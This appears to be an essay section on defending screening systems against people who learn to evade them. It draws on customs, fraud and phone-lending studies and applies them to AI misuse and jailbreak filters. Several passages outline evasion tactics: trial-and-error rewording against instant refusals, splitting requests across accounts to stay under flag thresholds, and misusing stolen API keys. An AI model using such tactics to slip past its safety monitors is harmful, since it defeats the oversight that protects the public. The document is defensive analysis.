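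### A random share of checks

Officers who choose some people by lottery catch fewer carriers today, but they can still catch carriers who learn the targeting rule. The table shows several ways to split the 1,000 checks in the original customs hall between the targeting rule and the lottery. The last two columns assume that carriers have learned the rule and that none of them fits it any more.

| Random checks, out of 1,000 | Hits now | Hits once carriers know the rule | Risk of a check for each carrier who knows the rule |
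|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 45 | 2 | 1% |
| 250 | 40 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 32 | 8 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16 | 10% |

A lottery of 100 checks mostly provides information, but a larger one can also deter carriers. In the inspection game, a 2.5% risk of a check was enough to outweigh a gain of $100. If carriers have the same stakes here, slightly more than 250 random checks would deter even those who know the rule perfectly, with a loss of eight hits. If they stand to gain $1,000, the risk has to reach 21%, which is impossible with 1,000 checks, however they are divided.

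Banks and insurers face a similar choice between investigating the likeliest frauds (exploitation) and investigating the cases that would most improve their model (exploration). *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists this trade-off among the field's research topics. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), if staff always investigate the likeliest frauds, the model's estimates may never converge on the truth, however many cases it learns from. For example, if an insurer's model starts out wrongly treating windscreen claims as honest, staff never investigate one and so never discover the error.

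Investigating claims purely at random would correct it but catch little fraud. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that the share of fraud found this way is proportional to the number of inspections, so checking 2% of transactions finds about 2% of the fraud.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* defines a compromise in which a claim's chance of being investigated is proportional to its estimated chance of being fraudulent. Suppose that 100 claims have an estimated 50% chance of being fraudulent, another 900 have a 1% chance, and staff can investigate 20. If staff chose the claims with the highest estimates, all 20 would come from the first group. Under the compromise, about 17 would come from the first group and three from the second. However, this is a weak defence against well-disguised fraud, because a claim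 that looks almost certainly honest still has almost no chance of being investigated.

A fixed exploration budget avoids that weakness if some of it is used for random checks. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes using the budget to check random payments, payments the model is unsure about, or a mixture. The algorithm in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) shifts checks towards whichever selection method has worked best recently, with limits that help it switch quickly when another becomes better. It worked well on benchmark datasets, but these contain past fraud, so they can't show how fraudsters would respond to the algorithm.

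Customs services have a strong reason to explore. The most common customs fraud is undervaluation, which means declaring goods below their real value to save duty. Inspectors check only a few declarations, starting with those likely to bring the largest penalties, so they learn the truth about only a small and unusual part of trade. *GraphFC* (2023), a system designed for this problem, also uses declarations that nobody inspected. Uninspected declarations can show what trade normally looks like, but they can't show which traders are lying.

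Suppose a customs service inspects 5,000 of 100,000 declarations, including 500 drawn by lottery from all 100,000. If traders invent a new trick and use it in 1% of declarations, inspectors should find about five cases among the 500, and the chance that they find none is below 1%.

An AI company would learn far less from the same lottery. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse, staff who read 500 random exchanges have a 0.5% chance of seeing one. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 300,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one, and nearly all of those would be private conversations of innocent people. Sampling only the exchanges that the filter classifies with the least confidence would take less reading. But when Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak filter mainly on such cases, it did no better than the filter they never retrained.

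### Slower feedback and secret rules

People learn to evade a check by watching how it responds to them, so a screener can slow them down by responding later. Suppose an attacker needs 20 rounds of trial and error to find wording that a filter misses. If the filter refuses at once, he may finish within an hour. If the company answers his requests but closes accounts only once a week, he needs 20 weeks, and he can't tell which of the week's requests gave him away.

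However, he gets his answers during the delay. Delay may suit spam or fake reviews, where another week does limited harm, but not questions about nerve agents. There is also little evidence that delay helps AI filters. The instant grading in Anthropic's public demo probably made the filter easier to beat, but Anthropic ran no version without it for comparison.

A screener can also keep the rule secret. Some African lenders decide whom to lend to by how applicants use their phones, and they don't publish the formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a fraudster who spent several months studying one such lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out the formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Secrecy protected the formula from ordinary borrowers, and from him for several months, but the lender had no warning when the secrecy failed.

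Screeners still have good reasons to publish their rules. People can't obey a rule they don't know, and they can't easily appeal a decision without knowing its grounds. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Publicity can also deter people, as announced campaigns did in the Rajasthan simulations.

Much of the conflict disappears if the screener publishes some things and hides others. Police can announce that they are testing drivers this month without saying which road they will be on. An AI company can publish what it forbids, the penalty and the way to appeal, but keep secret the signals its filter uses. That doesn't fully satisfy someone who loses an account because of one of those signals, so staff who decide appeals should be able to see them.

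### Retraining, and why it can go round in circles

Companies usually combine secrecy with retraining, so that a rule has changed by the time people work it out. Retraining requires fresh labels, preferably from a random sample and not just from exchanges the filter flagged. These labels take a lot of reviewers' time to collect when violations are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is misuse, a reviewer who reads 500 a day finds one example every 20 working days on average.

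Piet and colleagues avoided most of that expense by letting their filter label its own data, but nobody was trying to beat that filter.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated what can happen when people respond. A decision-maker sets payments according to three kinds of behaviour, and the one that predicts best is also the easiest to fake. The table shows each rule's average squared error, first on the data used to build it and then after people have adjusted to it.

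| Rule | Error on its training data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Rule that expects faking | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule relies on the easily faked behaviour, so people fake it. That behaviour no longer predicts anything in the new data, so the retrained rule ignores it. People then stop faking it and it becomes a good predictor again, so the next retrained rule uses it. The spam program in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment dropped words and later brought them back in much the same way. Every rule looks acceptable or better in the test its designers run before releasing it.

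These numbers come from settings that make faking unusually damaging, and the circle results partly from discarding old data. In an earlier version of the work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) also retrained a rule on the data from all previous rounds. Its error in use fell from 3,961 to 4.4 after three retrainings, compared with 1.9 for a rule designed from the start to account for faking. They stress that closing the remaining gap would take over a thousand rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first three. A company that retrains its filter should therefore keep old jailbreaks in the training data, even those that nobody seems to use any more.

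Retraining in a hurry can also mean more false alarms, as it did after the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

A rule designed to account for faking gives less weight to behavior that is easy to fake. To build one, designers have to know how hard each behavior is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made.

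In some weeks participants got a flat payment and used their phones as usual. In others the app offered money for changing one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that small changes are easy and large ones increasingly hard:

cost of faking = ½ × c × (change in behaviour)²

A person keeps changing his behaviour until one more step costs as much as it earns, which gives

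change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ c

The bigger *c* is, the harder the behaviour is to fake. The estimates are about 0.035 U.S. cents for sending a text and 0.48 cents for making a call. A standard rule for recognising high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and paid 0.625 cents for each call made. Under the formula, people would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week but making only one extra call. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents and kept most of the reward for calls.

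Faking harms a prediction only when people fake by different amounts, because the designer can subtract an amount that is the same for everyone. Someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of, say, a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. When they disclosed it, people saw a formula in plain language and sliders for working out the payment (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). The table gives the typical error in dollars, the gap between what people received and what their real characteristics should have earned them. Average payments were between $3.50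 and $4.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for faking | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, or 11% above its own when secret. When nobody had a reason to fake, the robust rule's error was about 2% higher than the standard rule's. For the high-earner rule alone, the robust version's advantage under disclosure was within the margin of error, so the result depends on all the rules together.

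Secrecy worked well in this experiment, largely because people guessed wrong. When they didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that lost them money, compared with 25% when they did. But they had only weekly challenges in which to learn and could gain at most $10, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to learn and much more to gain.

The experiment also tested fairly weak rules. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, and the rules used at most three behaviours so that people could read them on a small screen. A misuse filter draws on far more information, and the people trying to evade it may be professionals.

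Measuring the cost of faking can be expensive because it requires paying people to fake. A survey with hypothetical questions is cheaper. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a high-earner rule based on survey answers would have achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement under disclosure, and that a survey-based intelligence rule would have achieved none.

An AI company could apply the idea by paying testers to imitate innocent users and recording how much time and money they need to fake each signal. Rewording a request takes very little of either. Building up a year of ordinary work on one account, or a payment history in a real company's name, takes more. Honest new customers have neither, so a filter that relies on these signals will treat them more harshly.

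### Judging accounts instead of single requests

A user who can disguise one request may still be detected over many. Suppose a sensitive detector flags 1% of honest requests and 10% of a malicious user's requests. It is far too inaccurate to justify refusing individual requests. But if the company counts each account's flags over 100 requests and investigates every account with at least five, it will investigate 98% of malicious accounts and only 0.34% of honest ones.

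Even at that small percentage, staff overseeing a million honest accounts and 100 malicious ones would have to investigate about 3,400 honest accounts alongside 98 malicious ones, a hit rate under 3%. Closing all the flagged accounts automatically would be indefensible. The calculation also treats flags as independent, which is unfair to security researchers and others whose legitimate work looks suspicious every day.

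An attacker can respond by spreading his 100 requests over 20 accounts. Each account sends only five requests, and practically no account reaches five flags. The company then has to link the accounts, as Anthropic says it did with several distillation networks. Those cases don't show what share of such operations Anthropic finds.

Pattern analysis requires storing conversations, which reduces everyone's privacy and is a particular problem for companies with confidential work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives approved security professionals more freedom to use Claude, generally requires them to accept data retention so that Anthropic can monitor misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models don't have to accept data retention for internal work.

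### Checking who is asking

Verification makes a new attempt more expensive. In the earlier example, a user who could gain $100 and lose a $20 account would give up only if the filter caught more than 83% of attempts. If he would instead lose a verified status worth $5,000 to his business, a 2% catch rate is enough to deter him. Verification also makes banned accounts more expensive to replace. An attacker who uses up 20 accounts for each success pays $400 if an account costs $20, but $10,000 if he has to buy a false identity for $500 each time.

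OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced such checks for cybersecurity in 2026, because the same request can come from someone protecting a network or someone attacking it. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is meant to give defenders broad access that grows with trust, validation and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). It began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals show government identification. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

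Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces plans to expand Anthropic's separate verification programme, which now has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they can do | Target for a decision |
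|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analyse malware, respond to incidents, confirm software flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None; reviewed with the U.S. government |

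Honest applicants have to spend time on paperwork and give up some privacy. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof has to show a year of business registration, certificates for two testers and evidence of recent work. Claude can still block work that approved users are allowed to do.

Identity checks fail if a criminal takes over an approved account, so both programmes also protect logins. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the thieves who used a stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they also stole the next key.

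Anthropic has not published a rate of misuse among its programme's verified users, or a comparison with misuse before verification. The ordinary filter's hit rate could be a misleading measure of whether verification reduces misuse. Suppose the filter flags 500 exchanges, of which 10 are real misuse and 200 come from professionals who then get verified and no longer trigger it. The hit rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though the amount of misuse has not changed.

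### What has been tested on misuse filters

| Remedy | Causes it addresses | Evidence from AI misuse filters |
|---|---|---|
| Random share of checks | Learning of the targeting rule; disguise, if reviewers can recognise it | Argument only |
| Slower feedback, secret signals | Disguise | Argument, plus a demo with no comparison group |
| Retraining | Drift and disguise | Tested on collected jailbreaks, but not on users who respond |
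| Signals expensive to fake | Disguise | Argument only; the field experiment concerned phone use |
| Judging whole accounts | Disguise, and moves between accounts | Individual cases, with no measure of what it misses |
| Verified access | Moves between accounts; may also deter | In use, with no published effect on misuse |

None of these stops an attacker from switching to a model that runs on his own computer.

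### Remedies that get in each other's way

The Chilean fish inspections showed that frequent checks deter people but also help them learn how to pass. A misuse filter is an extreme case because it checks every request and users usually see the result at once. The fisheries service could inspect less often, but a company that checked fewer requests would let dangerous ones through. The company can withhold the reasons for a refusal, but then honest users don't know what to change.

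Björkegren and colleagues object that a randomised rule defeats a main purpose of transparency, which is letting people know how they will be judged. This objection applies more to loan decisions than to random inspections, because a customs service can announce that it opens one bag in forty at random without helping smugglers.

Verification also requires openness, so Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts from each kind of applicant. This saves honest firms time but also shows impostors what to forge. To limit that risk, Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, to screenshots or LinkedIn profiles, which are easier to fake. However, a criminal who works for an approved firm doesn't need to fake anything and faces weaker filters than the public does.

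The hardest conflict is between stopping an attacker and learning from him. If a company closes his account at the first flag, it sees little of his method and he returns under another name. If it watches him for longer, it gets better training data and more chances to link his accounts, but some of his requests succeed. With a filter that catches 99% of attempts, an attacker who sends 100 harmful requests a day would get about seven answers during a week of watching.
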